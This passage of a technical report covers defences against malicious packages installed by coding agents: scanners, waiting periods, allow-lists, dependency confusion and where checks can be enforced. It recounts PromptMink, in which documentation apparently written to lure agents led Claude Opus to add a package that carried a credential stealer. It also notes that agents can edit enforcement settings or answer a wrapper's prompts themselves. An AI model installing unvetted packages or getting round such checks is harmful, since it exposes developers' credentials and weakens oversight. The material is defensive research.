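A checker can look up a version immediately if the agent specifies one. Twist and Zhang (2025) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, and that 75.0% of those pull requests specified a version. If the agent doesn't specify a version, the package manager usually picks the newest release. That release is less likely to have a known flaw, but an attacker might have published it an hour ago.

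### Reading the files without running them

Static analysis examines a package's files and returns a list of suspicious passages, a score or a verdict. It can find malware that nobody has reported. But harmful and harmless programs use the same functions, so code that reads the computer's name and opens a network connection might be stealing information or sending an error report.

In its static mode, the scanner Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. Another scanner, GuardDog, looks for stronger evidence, such as code that reads sensitive data and then sends it over the network. A third, IntelGuard, gives a language model parts of the package together with similar examples of known malware.

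Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The table shows five of the tools, with Packj in both modes. The share of harmless packages flagged is calculated from the study's precision and recall.

| Tool | Method | Malware found | Harmless packages flagged | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% | Not reported |
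| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% | 7.9 |
| GuardDog | Data flow and other rules | 89.9% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples | 93.8% | 1.5% | Not reported |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% | 146.3 |
| Packj, trace mode | Running the package | 95.5% | 63.9% | 17.9 |

IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large difference in detection comes from how they used it. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own earlier conclusions, which often leads it to drop a correct warning. The team had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so Socket's commercial service may do better.

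The results may overstate how well GuardDog and OSSGadget detect malware. The experts who labelled the malware used these two tools to decide which parts of each package to inspect. If both tools missed the harmful code, the experts were more likely to miss it too and drop the package from the test.

Some scanners also get worse as malware changes. One classifier found 87% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023, because attackers had switched to shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages. IntelGuard found at least 91% in every period from 2021 on.

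### What a warning means when malware is rare

Nearly half the packages in this test were malicious. Malware is much rarer in normal use, so a larger share of the warnings are false. Suppose GuardDog checks 100,000 packages and 100 of them are malicious. At the rates in the table, it would find 90 of the 100 and also flag about 2,450 harmless packages, so only one warning in 28 would be correct. The true share of correct warnings may be somewhat higher, because popular packages cause more false alarms than others.

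One remedy is to run a fast scanner first, then a more careful one on the packages it flags. If a tool acts only when both GuardDog and IntelGuard flag a package, it finds 86.3% of the malware in the test and flags 0.4% of the harmless packages. In the example above, nearly one warning in five would then be correct.

Another option is to have the scanner flag a package only when the evidence is stronger. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a PyPI scanner that its developers set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Over 37 days it scanned 91,949 packages and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day. More than half the warnings were correct, although a live trial can't show how much malware the scanner missed. For a large company that used 1,596 packages, the developers accepted a false-alarm rate of 10% and still had only 1.24 false alarms a day.

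### Running the package in isolation

Dynamic analysis installs and runs a package in a sandbox, an isolated environment containing nothing valuable, and records which files the package opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. A person then reviews the record, or software checks it against rules. Attackers gain little by scrambling the text of their code, because the sandbox records what the code does.

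Packj's trace mode, the only tool in Guo and colleagues' test that relied mainly on a sandbox, found 95.5% of the malware but also flagged 63.9% of the harmless packages. A tool with better rules for judging what a package does in the sandbox might raise far fewer false alarms.

A sandbox can record only what happens during the test. Malware may check whether it is on a test machine, wait before acting, or start only when a program calls a particular function. A useful test therefore has to install the package, import it, and use it.

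### PromptMink: a harmless package that brings in malware

Scanning only the package an agent names will miss malware in that package's dependencies. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes such a case. Pezo wrote it for ReversingLabs, a security firm that sells a package scanner.

The attackers published an npm package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, which offered functions for working with cryptocurrency and contained no malicious code. Most of its dependencies were popular, legitimate packages, but one was the attackers' own @validate-sdk/v2, which was described as a data validation tool but stole passwords, keys and other secrets. On February 28, 2026, a change to openpaw-graveyard, a cryptocurrency trading program, added @solana-launchpad/sdk. The project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author of the change.

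A checker that scanned only @solana-launchpad/sdk would have found harmless code. To find the malware, it would have had to work out the full dependency tree and scan every package in it before any of them ran. An earlier study cited by Guo and colleagues found that an average npm package relies on 79 others. Scanning all 80 one at a time would take GuardDog about three and a half minutes and SocketAI more than three hours. A tool can save most of this time by keeping the results for versions it has already scanned.

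On October 7, 2025, the day npm removed an earlier malicious package, @hash-validator/v2, the attackers republished the same code as @validate-sdk/v2. A search for the new name would have found no advisory, but comparing its files with those of the removed package would have found a match. The attackers later hid the malicious code inside compiled programs, which a scanner that reads only JavaScript would miss.

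Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents. He found one other case, in which a bot wrote that it had used @solana-launchpad/sdk because the package had a function it needed. He also writes that the attackers' packages have tricked coding agents more successfully than people, but gives no figures.

### PhantomRaven: code that was never on npm

Even a scan of every package on the registry can miss code hosted elsewhere. npm lets a package list a dependency by web address instead of by name. Koi Security, which sells a scanner that runs packages, found 126 malicious npm packages that used this feature in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The packages had more than 86,000 downloads in total.

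The copy of such a package on npm could be a short program that printed "Hello, world!" Its npm page showed no dependencies. When someone installed it, npm downloaded a second package from the attacker's server, and that package's install script stole credentials.

Koi found the campaign because several packages contacted the same outside server during installation. Running a package can reveal this behaviour, but the attacker's server could send harmless code to a researcher and malware to a company. A simpler defence is to refuse any dependency that comes from a web address. Version 11 of pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, does this by default for transitive dependencies.

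The campaign began in August 2025, and npm removed 21 of the packages that month. The attacker then uploaded 80 more, and at least 80 packages were still active when Koi published its report on October 29, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. Endor Labs, another security firm, later found 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026, and 81 were still on npm when it published its findings.

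The goji-js-org advisory belongs to the PhantomRaven campaign, but its first date is December 2024, eight months before Koi says the campaign began. Someone may have used the name for malware earlier, in which case a lookup could have flagged it from the campaign's first day.

### How waiting periods work

A waiting period refuses any version that is too new. Under a seven-day rule, the package manager accepts a version only if

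time of installation − time of publication ≥ 7 days

If the newest version fails this test, the package manager can choose an older one that still meets the project's requirements. The rule usually applies to each version separately, so a ten-year-old package can have a release that is too new.

| Tool | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | One day by default |
| npm, Yarn, Bun and uv | Available as a setting |
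| Dependabot, ordinary updates | Three days by default |
| Dependabot, security updates | None |

Dependabot is GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026, it has by default waited three days after a new release before proposing it (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). This delays only Dependabot's own proposals, so it has no effect when an agent runs `npm install`.

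pnpm's default is also less strict than it appears. In version 11.1.3, if pnpm selects a version that is less than a day old, it can add that version to a list of exceptions and continue. A developer who wants a firm block has to turn on the strict setting.

Before Dependabot had a default waiting period, few projects set one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories (9%) had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. None had abandoned it completely, but the study didn't measure whether it had stopped any malware.

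Suppose an attacker takes over a well-known package and publishes a malicious version 4.2.1 at 9:00 on Monday. Someone notices at 15:00, and the registry removes it. An agent that installs the package at 11:00 would normally get version 4.2.1. With a seven-day rule it gets 4.2.0, and version 4.2.1 is gone long before it is old enough to install.

Suppose another attacker registered an invented name on June 1 and uploaded malware that nobody has reported. An agent installs it on September 1. The release is 92 days old, so the seven-day rule allows it.

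| Malicious release | Age at installation | Seven-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a well-known package, found after six hours | 2 hours | Installs the previous version |
| Invented name, registered two days ago | 2 days | Installs nothing, because there is no older version |
| Invented name, registered three months ago | 92 days | Installs the malware |

### How long malware stays on a registry

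The value of a waiting period depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. pnpm's developers say registries remove most malicious versions of compromised packages within an hour, but their announcement gives no data. Individual cases vary widely.

| Case | Time before removal or discovery | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked versions of chalk and debug, September 2025 | About two hours | Yes |
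| aes-create-ipheriv, an early PromptMink package | About two weeks | No |
| @validate-sdk/v2, the later PromptMink package | On npm for 144 days before the change to openpaw-graveyard | No |
| A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials | More than three and a half years | No |

Waiting periods work well against attacks like the hijacked releases of chalk, debug and about a dozen related packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that people download these packages more than two billion times a week in total, so someone was likely to notice a problem quickly. By contrast, the credential-stealing package that *CHASE* (2026) describes had only 37,100 downloads between March 2021 and its discovery in November 2024.

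A package that an attacker publishes under an invented name is more like the second kind, because it starts with no users who might notice a change. A waiting period therefore probably protects better against hijacked releases of popular packages than against slopsquatting. The table covers only a few cases, however, and can't include malware that nobody has found.

PromptMink also shows that falling back to an older version doesn't always help, because @validate-sdk/v2 was malicious from its first release.

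### Objections to waiting

A waiting period can delay a security fix as well as an attack. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that links outdated dependencies with greater security risk. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, and pnpm lets developers exempt particular packages from the waiting period. A few projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had exempted packages such as cryptographic libraries, which may need urgent fixes.

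If a maintainer fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, an automatic tool may still treat the release as an ordinary update and hold it back. Permanently exempting a package also lets a hijacked release of it through at once. In Singla and colleagues' study, a fixed version already existed for most of the vulnerable versions that agents chose. The study doesn't report how old those fixes were, so it is unclear how often a seven-day rule would have delayed them.

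Waiting also relies on someone else finding the malware first. Security firms and researchers scan new releases without waiting for victims, and maintainers may notice a release they didn't make. Automatic scans led to the discovery of PhantomRaven, for example, and of the malicious PyPI packages in *One Detector Fits All*. If malware came to light only when it harmed a user, and everyone waited seven days, it would just be discovered a week later. This problem is more serious for malware that stays inactive in a sandbox or attacks only certain companies, because it may do nothing unusual until it reaches a real target.

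Holding back new releases can also break builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an automated build that failed because pnpm rejected a version of caniuse-lite that was less than five hours old. The project depended on caniuse-lite only indirectly, and the package's maintainers publish a new version almost every day.

### Blocking install scripts

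Most known npm malware uses install scripts. Guo and colleagues found that 72.2% of the malicious versions in their test used them, while an earlier study they cite found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages. Blocking these scripts therefore stops many attacks and affects relatively few legitimate packages, though some of those need the scripts. Prisma, a database tool, uses one to generate code.

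The command `npm install --ignore-scripts` installs packages without running their install scripts. According to HEAL Security, the `allowBuilds` setting in pnpm 11 controls which packages may run build scripts during installation. For Python, pip's `--only-binary` option avoids running build steps by accepting only prebuilt packages, but some packages are not available in that form.

For 21.2% of the malicious npm versions, the attack was entirely in the install script, so blocking the script would have stopped it. In many others, the harmful code was in index.js, the file that loads by default when a program imports an npm package. That code may still run if a developer blocks the install script and then uses the package.

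Malicious packages on PyPI also usually attack during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports finding 219 malicious packages there in three months, of which 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when imported. At the time, attackers could usually count on their installation code running. If more package managers block it, attackers can move their code to the import stage.

Some malware already runs outside install scripts. The malicious code in chalk ran inside browser applications that loaded the package, and @validate-sdk/v2 hid its theft in functions that looked useful. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped either one. A coding agent often runs a program immediately after installing its packages, to test its work, so the block may delay this kind of malware by only a few seconds, or not at all with `npx`.

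## Allow-lists and curated registries

An allow-list names the packages that developers and agents may install, and they may install nothing else. Scanners and waiting periods, by contrast, let a package in unless something counts against it. With an allow-list, a checker can stop an invented or malicious package without recognizing it as one, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list and keep it up to date.

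### Four designs, from loose to strict

The loosest allow-list contains only names. If flask is on it, anyone may install any version of flask. Even this stops most slopsquatting, because a name a model has just invented won't be on the list, even if an attacker has registered it.

A stricter list adds a version range, such as 4.2.0 or later but below 5.0. This rules out old releases with known flaws and major versions that nobody has tried. However, it can still allow a hijacked release, which usually takes the next version number, such as 4.2.1.

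A lock file closes this gap by recording exact versions and their checksums. If it lists version 4.2.0, the package manager doesn't move to 4.2.1, and if somebody replaces the 4.2.0 file, the checksum no longer matches. A matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone locked it, so a file that was already malicious then would still pass.

A curated registry holds only copies of reviewed packages, and the company's package managers download from no other source. This restriction also covers transitive dependencies and projects without a lock file.

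| Design | What it refuses that the previous design lets through | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved names | (First design) Every name that nobody has approved | Any version of an approved package |
| Names with version ranges | Versions outside the range | A hijacked release inside the range |
| Exact versions with checksums | New releases, and changed files under an old version number | Malware already present when someone locked the version |
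| Curated registry | Locked packages that nobody reviewed, including transitive ones | Malware that the reviewers missed |

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) includes a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals. Of these, 51% said their organization had a curated list of approved components, 47% said it had an automated approval process and 41% said it relied on manual approval. Respondents could choose several answers. JFrog sells registry software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

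### Why a lock file alone doesn't stop an agent

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found lock files in 81.4% of 4,859 popular GitHub projects. But not all package managers treat the lock file as binding. If it conflicts with the project's list of direct dependencies, `npm install` silently overrides it and picks versions that fit the list, whereas `npm ci` stops with an error. Poetry also stops by default, but pnpm does so only with `--frozen-lockfile` and Pipenv only with `--deploy`.

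Even strict enforcement of the lock file doesn't help when an agent adds a new package. Running `npm install` with a package name adds that package to both `package.json` and the lock file, so the two files agree. If the package is an attacker's, the lock file now holds the correct checksum of the attacker's code, and colleagues who run `npm ci` will install the same malware.

A lock file therefore works as an allow-list only if someone reviews every change to it. This is tedious because npm's lock files are long and full of extra details such as licences and funding links. The developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed complained that lock files are hard to read.

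### A request for a new package

Developers eventually need a package that isn't on the allow-list. One interviewee in *The current state of security* (2024), a study of German software companies, said anyone could use the libraries on a list, but corporate IT had to approve any others. Another said his team mostly chose established libraries, and a third company didn't explicitly check libraries beforehand.

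*S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (Zahan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a meeting of 13 practitioners from 11 companies. In one process they discussed, two people inspected a component by hand. Developers had to open a ticket with a compliance team, which the participants considered painful. The process mainly enforced licences and other compliance rules, so an "approved" package had not necessarily had a security review.

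The most detailed procedure comes from Zajdel, Costa and Mili (2022), in *Open Source Software*, who describe the plans of an American health insurer with 400 developers. A committee of security specialists and other experts would ask six questions about each new component:

- Does an approved component already do this?
- How many known vulnerabilities does it have, and how serious are they?
- Is anyone actively maintaining it?
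- Who maintains it?
- How do the maintainers deal with security problems?
- What does its history of reported bugs look like?

A newly registered slopsquatting package would do badly on most of these questions, since it has no history and no known maintainer. But none of them covers the mistakes a coding model makes, so when a model suggested the package, a reviewer should also ask where the name came from and whether the real project's website uses it.

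The insurer's database gives each version one of four statuses: not reviewed, approved, deprecated or rejected. It also stores a start date and an end date, so an approval can expire. When the committee approves a newer version, it may deprecate the older one. Dangerous versions are removed quickly, and the rest are phased out on a plan.

Companies handle later versions in different ways. In JFrog's survey, 29% said a person reviews every update, 26% said they accept an update automatically if it passes their scans, and 21% said they keep a strict list of approved versions.

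The insurer planned to record a library it had not seen before as "not reviewed" and let the build continue for a set time while somebody looked into it, rather than refuse the library by default. Even a disallowed library would get one reprieve. The company had not yet enforced the blocking rules when the paper appeared. A grace period is reasonable for a library with a known flaw, but not for a slopsquatting package, which can steal a password during the first build.

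Each approval also needs an owner, and the request should name a team rather than an individual. Participants at the summit recalled policies that made whoever first introduced a dependency responsible for updating it, which failed when that person changed jobs. Such a policy makes even less sense if an agent introduced the dependency.

### One approval, many packages

Approving a package means accepting all of its dependencies, direct and indirect. These are easy to check for Jinja2, a Python library for filling in text templates, because it requires only MarkupSafe, which has no dependencies of its own.

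The npm package @asyncapi/modelina, which generates data models from descriptions of programming interfaces, is more typical. This is part of its tree, from the files that Gamage and colleagues reproduce:

```
@asyncapi/modelina 3.8.0
├── @apidevtools/json-schema-ref-parser ^11.1.0
│   └── @jsdevtools/ono ^7.1.3
└── (at least three more direct dependencies)
```

The developer asked only for the first line, and the other direct dependencies can also bring in their own packages. The ^ marks a range, so ^11.1.0 means 11.1.0 or any later version below 12. A reviewer who approves modelina 3.8.0 by name and version therefore also accepts future releases of json-schema-ref-parser, unless a lock file or curated registry fixes the version.

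The insurer records only direct dependencies, because its developers can't choose the versions of indirect ones. That is reasonable for ordinary flaws, but it would have missed PromptMink, in which the agent added a clean package with a dependency that stole credentials. Reviewing every dependency by hand isn't realistic either, since the 79 dependencies of an average npm package would take about 13 hours at ten minutes each. A workable compromise is for people to review the direct dependency while software scans the rest of the tree and pins the exact versions. Dependency trees also overlap, so each new approval adds fewer unknown packages as the list grows.

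### What approval costs

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers are measurements. Suppose a company has 200 developers, each developer requests three new packages a month, and a review takes ten minutes:

200 × 3 × 10 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a month

This is a little under two thirds of a full-time job. If half the requests were for packages someone had already requested, the figure would fall to 50 hours. If every request brought in five unfamiliar dependencies and each also got a ten-minute review, it would rise to 600 hours.

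Agents could raise or lower the number. Bloom Security estimates that agents install 70 packages per computer each month, which would mean 14,000 installations a month at this company. If one in ten involved a package that wasn't on the list, reviewers would need 233 hours a month. But most installations probably repeat earlier ones, and Twist and Zhang found that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of their pull requests.

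Package approval often takes a week or more. Tidelift, a company that works with open-source maintainers, surveyed nearly 700 people in December 2021. Among respondents whose company had an approval process, 11% said approval took less than a day and 39% said it took a week or more. In organizations with more than 10,000 employees, 56% waited at least a week. In JFrog's newer survey, 50% reported a typical wait of a week or longer, down from 68% a year earlier, and the share waiting at least two weeks fell from 41% to 23%. JFrog suggests that automation explains the improvement, but the survey didn't test this. The two surveys covered different groups, so together they don't show a trend since 2021.

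Neither survey reports how many requests reviewers refuse or how often developers get around the process. JFrog warns that long waits encourage workarounds and that manual approvals are the first thing people skip when a deadline is close. This is plausible, but JFrog gives no count. Its nearest figure is that 38% of respondents named handling security exemptions among their most time-consuming tasks.

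### How a public package can replace a private one

Companies also write packages for internal use and keep them in a private registry. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, and the package manager installs the public one instead.

Suppose a company called Halden has an internal Python package, halden-auth, at version 1.4.0. An attacker who learns the name, perhaps from a project file published by mistake, uploads halden-auth 50.0.0 to PyPI. Halden's developers use pip with the option `--extra-index-url`, which adds the private registry to the public one. As Willison (2021) points out, pip then checks both registries and installs the highest version it finds, which is the attacker's. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same problem in PHP.

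The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed this attack in February 2021. He had used it to run his own code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, and earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting it.

On npm, the usual defence is a scope, a package-name prefix that belongs to an organization. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) advises companies to use scopes for internal packages and to keep an .npmrc settings file in each project. Halden would rename its package @halden/auth, and the settings file would make npm fetch every package with the @halden/ prefix only from the private registry. Halden should also claim the scope on the public registry, in case a computer lacks the settings file.

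For pip, CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* recommends `--index-url`, which replaces the public registry with a single private one instead of adding to it. The private registry then has to supply the public packages too, and if it offers the highest version from either source, the same problem remains. Microsoft (2021) added a protection to its private registry service, Azure Artifacts, that keeps out public versions of private packages unless the company using the service allows them.

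*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that all these defences depend on settings, and the package itself carries no protection. But npm's lock file records the address each package came from, so a reviewer could notice if an internal package came from the public registry.

### Internal-sounding names that models invent

Birsan had to find out what companies called their private packages, but an attacker with a coding model may not need to. If Halden's code already uses halden-auth and halden-db, a model adding logging may well suggest halden-logging, even though nobody at Halden has written such a package. An attacker can ask a model to guess such names, then register them publicly.

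SLSA (2024) describes a common configuration in which the package manager looks for each package in the company's private registry first and tries the public one only if it isn't there. This protects halden-auth, which is in the private registry, but not halden-logging, which isn't, so the package manager gets the attacker's copy from the public registry.

| Configuration | Attacker copies halden-auth | Attacker registers halden-logging |
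|---|---|---|
| Both registries, highest version wins | Installs the attacker's package | Installs the attacker's package |
| Private registry first, then public | Installs the private package | Installs the attacker's package |
| Single curated registry | Installs the private package | Returns an error |

A scope gives the same protection as the last row if the model uses it, because npm looks for @halden/logging only in the private registry. But the model might omit the scope or write @halden-internal/logging, whose scope the settings file doesn't cover. Attackers already publish under similar scopes. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) lists @ibm-ptc/greet-me and @swiggy-private/analytics among malicious packages that imitate internal packages of IBM and the delivery company Swiggy.

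It is unclear how often models invent internal names. Spracklen's and Churilov's prompts were general programming questions, not tasks inside a company's own code, and no well-documented attack combines the two methods. But Halden can remove the risk with the same settings that prevent ordinary dependency confusion, as long as it doesn't rely on the private-first rule.

### Whether to refuse by default

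An allow-list refuses packages by default, so it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. It would refuse all 25 of the invented names that people registered after Churilov's test, until somebody approved them.

An allow-list can also reduce the number of libraries that do the same job. The insurer's Java projects used 60 web frameworks, 54 logging libraries and 18 libraries for reading XML files. All 20 known vulnerabilities in the XML libraries came from eight of them. Agreeing on one or two of the other ten would have removed those flaws and left developers with less to learn.

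The main objection is delay, especially for an agent that could otherwise finish the task in minutes. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a meeting on government software, suggested a "paved path", where the secure option is also the easy one. If the list already covers what most projects need, few people will have to wait.

Allow-lists also go out of date. The insurer saw three to five new vulnerabilities a day in versions it was already using, so a version that was safe when approved may not stay safe. The problem is worst for lists that approve only exact versions, because they block new releases that contain fixes as well as those that contain attacks. JFrog says lists of approved AI tools and models similarly offer little protection if nobody keeps scanning what is on them.

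Allow-lists can also reinforce models' preference for established packages, a drawback that is harder to see. A committee that asks who maintains a package will tend to favour large organizations and old projects. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that eight models also strongly preferred established libraries. None of them used Polars, a data library from 2020, although it was gaining followers on GitHub twice as fast as its established rival. If the model doesn't suggest a newer package and the list doesn't include it, nobody may ever request it. For security alone, the overlap between the models' preferences and the list helps, because fewer suggested packages are refused.

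The most serious weakness of an allow-list is that packages can be approved without real review. Ten minutes is enough to check a name, a maintainer and a licence, but not to read the code. Checking the licence may not be the best use of that time, since *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that licence problems were rare in the libraries models chose. Developers will also trust a bad package on the list more than they would if there were no list.

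On balance, refusing unlisted packages by default is worthwhile for agents that install packages without asking, provided that people don't have to review every package. A curated registry could automatically admit packages that existed before the model's training cutoff and pass a malware scan. Reviewers could then focus on recent and unfamiliar packages, which would include any slopsquatting packages.

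### Giving the model the list in advance

An agent given the list could choose an approved package from the start. A list of one or two thousand names fits easily into a current model's prompt, and the agent could search a longer one. But nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces refusals.

The closest evidence comes from retrieval, which adds a few real package names to the prompt. Djire and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, whose rate fell only from 16.14% to 12.24%. These were small models, and the names came from a public registry. A current agent might follow a complete company list much more reliably.

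Restricting the model to package names on the allow-list would prevent refusals of the install commands the restriction covers, but the model might then write its own version of something a good library already does. A useful experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without the list, count the refusals, and check whether the finished programs work.

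## Where the check is enforced and which installs it misses

An allow-list or a malware scan protects only the installs that pass through it. A company can apply the same check in the model's instructions, on the agent's commands, in a wrapper around the package manager, at its own registry, in its network settings or when code is merged, and each place misses different installs. Most places also miss things that aren't packages, such as code an agent copies directly from GitHub.

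### Six places to enforce a rule

A hook is a small program that the coding tool runs before it carries out an agent's command. It reads the command and can block it. A wrapper runs the package manager for the user and checks what is about to be installed. A proxy registry is a server between the package manager and the public registry that can block downloads. A sandbox confines the agent and every program it starts, and can have network rules that list the addresses they may contact.

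| Place | What it sees | When it acts | Who can switch it off | Has a refused package's code already run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or lookup tool | Names the model decides to look up | While the model plans | The model, by not using it | No, if the model checks first |
| Hook | The text of each agent command | Just before the command runs | Anyone who can edit the coding tool's settings | No |
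| Wrapper | Packages about to be installed, including transitive ones | Before or during the download | Anyone who can edit the developer's shell settings | No |
| Proxy registry | Every request that reaches it | Before the download | Its administrators, or anyone who can point the package manager elsewhere | No |
| Sandbox with network rules | Files and network addresses, but not package names | While the code runs | Whoever sets up the sandbox | Usually, but only inside the sandbox |
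| Check before merging | The finished change and its lock file | After the agent's work | The project's administrators | Possibly, on the agent's machine |

### Advice to the model and controls outside it

A team can write "look up every package before installing it" in an agent's instructions, or give the agent a tool for searching the registry. Neither enforces the check, because the lookup happens only if the model follows the instruction or calls the tool. A check outside the model runs regardless of what the model writes.

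The clearest measurement of how unreliable advice can be covers GitHub repositories rather than packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Cursor's command-line agent to clone recent projects, giving only each project's name, so the agent had to work out which account owned it. In 1,381 usable runs, the agent named the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in 32% of the runs.

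The agent had a search tool in every run, but whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. With Gemini 3 Flash, it searched in 99% of runs when asked to "clone X", but in 2% when asked to print a command for cloning X. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 21% and 49%.

Lookup tools can also check the wrong thing. Park (2025), in Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, gave Cursor three extra tools, for reading current documentation, searching the web and breaking a task into steps. Cursor still invented some package names, though fewer than the other agents he tested. In one Python project it listed "serverless", a name it had picked up from JavaScript. None of the three tools looked up exact package names on PyPI. The test was also small and hard, since Park ran only the ten tasks that had produced the most invented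 names, and some of them asked for nonexistent libraries by name.

Telling the model to look up a package name before using it is still useful, because a model that does this avoids a refused install later. But a rule that has to hold every time needs a control that the agent can't change. An agent usually runs with the developer's permissions, so it can often edit the same settings files. Settings that only an administrator can change, or a check on another machine, are safer.

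### Hooks and wrappers

A hook provides the best record of what the agent was trying to do, since it can log the session and the exact command. But it receives only the command's text. `npm install` without a package name installs everything in the project's dependency list, so the hook has to read that file too. If the agent runs a script that installs packages, the hook may receive only the script's name. It also doesn't run when a developer types the same command in an ordinary terminal.

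A wrapper works closer to the package manager. Socket describes one that starts a temporary proxy for a single command and checks each package before the package manager fetches it. Aikido also uses a local proxy. Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall* identifies the packages a command would install and checks them all before letting the command run.

| | Socket Firewall Free | Aikido Safe Chain | Datadog Supply Chain Firewall |
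|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The user puts `sfw` before the command | Shell aliases replace the usual commands | The user puts `scfw run` before the command, or sets this up once |
| Package managers | npm, Yarn, pnpm, pip, uv, Cargo | npm, Yarn, pnpm, Bun, pip, uv, Poetry and others | npm, pip, Poetry |
| What it blocks | Malware that a person has confirmed | Known malware and, for a set time, very new packages | Known malware |
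| What it only warns about | Malware that only an AI scan has flagged | (Not applicable) | Known flaws and very recent releases |
| Documented gaps | Cached packages, private registries, unscanned versions | Shells that haven't loaded the aliases | Subcommands it doesn't inspect |

These gaps matter most for newly registered packages. Socket states that its free edition doesn't block unknown or unscanned package versions. Its paid edition lets a company block them. Datadog's tool warns about a very recent release and asks whether to proceed, but an agent that ran the command may also answer the prompt.

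Coverage also depends on how the agent starts its commands. Aikido tells users to restart their terminal so that the aliases load, but an agent may use a shell that never loads them. Aikido provides a harmless test package that its tool should block. Asking the agent to install that package is a better test than installing it by hand.

Datadog's tool inspects only the install subcommand for npm and pip, and four subcommands for Poetry. It lets all other subcommands run without inspection, so a team should compare this list with the commands its agents use. The tool also runs in automated builds, where Datadog says it inspects supported commands in all later steps. This protects the build machine but doesn't decide whether a change may merge.

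### Proxy registries

A proxy registry checks packages when package managers request them, so developers don't need a wrapper on each machine. Thinkst's *Introducing Package Proxy* (2026) describes an open-source example, which a company uses by pointing its package managers to the proxy's address. The newsletter tl;dr sec explains that the proxy identifies the requested package, runs its checks, and either serves the package or returns a 404. By default it refuses packages less than ten days old.

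One proxy can apply the same waiting period to every package manager that uses it. Thinkst points out that uv can refuse anything published in the past week, while pip's own option takes a fixed date that somebody has to keep updating. But if the proxy returns a 404 when it blocks a package, neither the developer nor the agent can tell from the status code whether a rule blocked the package or the package doesn't exist.

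A proxy can check only the requests that pass through it. Semgrep is testing a malware firewall that relies on each machine's standard proxy settings, so it doesn't cover programs that don't use them. Socket offers a central proxy in its paid version. Replit, which hosts a coding agent, sends install requests from both users and the agent through a similar check. Packages already in a local cache need no download, so a proxy can't check them. Socket advises users to clear the cache when they start using its tool.

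### One install command at three points

Suppose an agent at Halden, the fictional company from the dependency-confusion example, runs `npm install example-charts`. The package is genuine and three years old, but it requires example-colors, which an attacker published two days ago with a malicious install script. (Both package names are made up.)

The hook reads the command, finds example-charts on Halden's allow-list and lets the command run. The package manager then requests example-charts from the proxy, reads its requirements and requests example-colors. The proxy blocks example-colors because it is less than ten days old, so the installation fails and the malicious script never runs.

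Without the proxy, npm would install both packages and run the script. When the agent proposed the change, the check before merging would find example-colors in the lock file. The check could block the change and protect Halden's other developers and its customers, but the script might already have stolen credentials from the agent's machine. Socket said it built an earlier npm wrapper because of this gap. It already scanned proposed changes on GitHub but had no good way to protect a developer's own machine.

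| | Hook | Proxy | Check before merging (if there is no proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages recorded | example-charts | Both | Both |
| Versions recorded | Only if the command gives one | Exact versions | Exact versions and checksums |
| Link to the source | The agent's session and command | The machine and time | The proposed change and its author |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse example-colors | Refuse the change |
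| What the record lacks | example-colors | The prompt behind the request | Packages that the agent installed and later removed |

An investigator can match the hook's and the proxy's records by machine and time to see which package arrived and which agent session asked for it. Datadog's wrapper can keep a local log of commands, outcomes and installed packages, and Datadog strongly encourages users to turn on this logging. According to Datadog's *Supply-Chain Firewall blocked package manager command*, a company can also set an alert for commands that the wrapper automatically blocked.

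### What a sandbox limits

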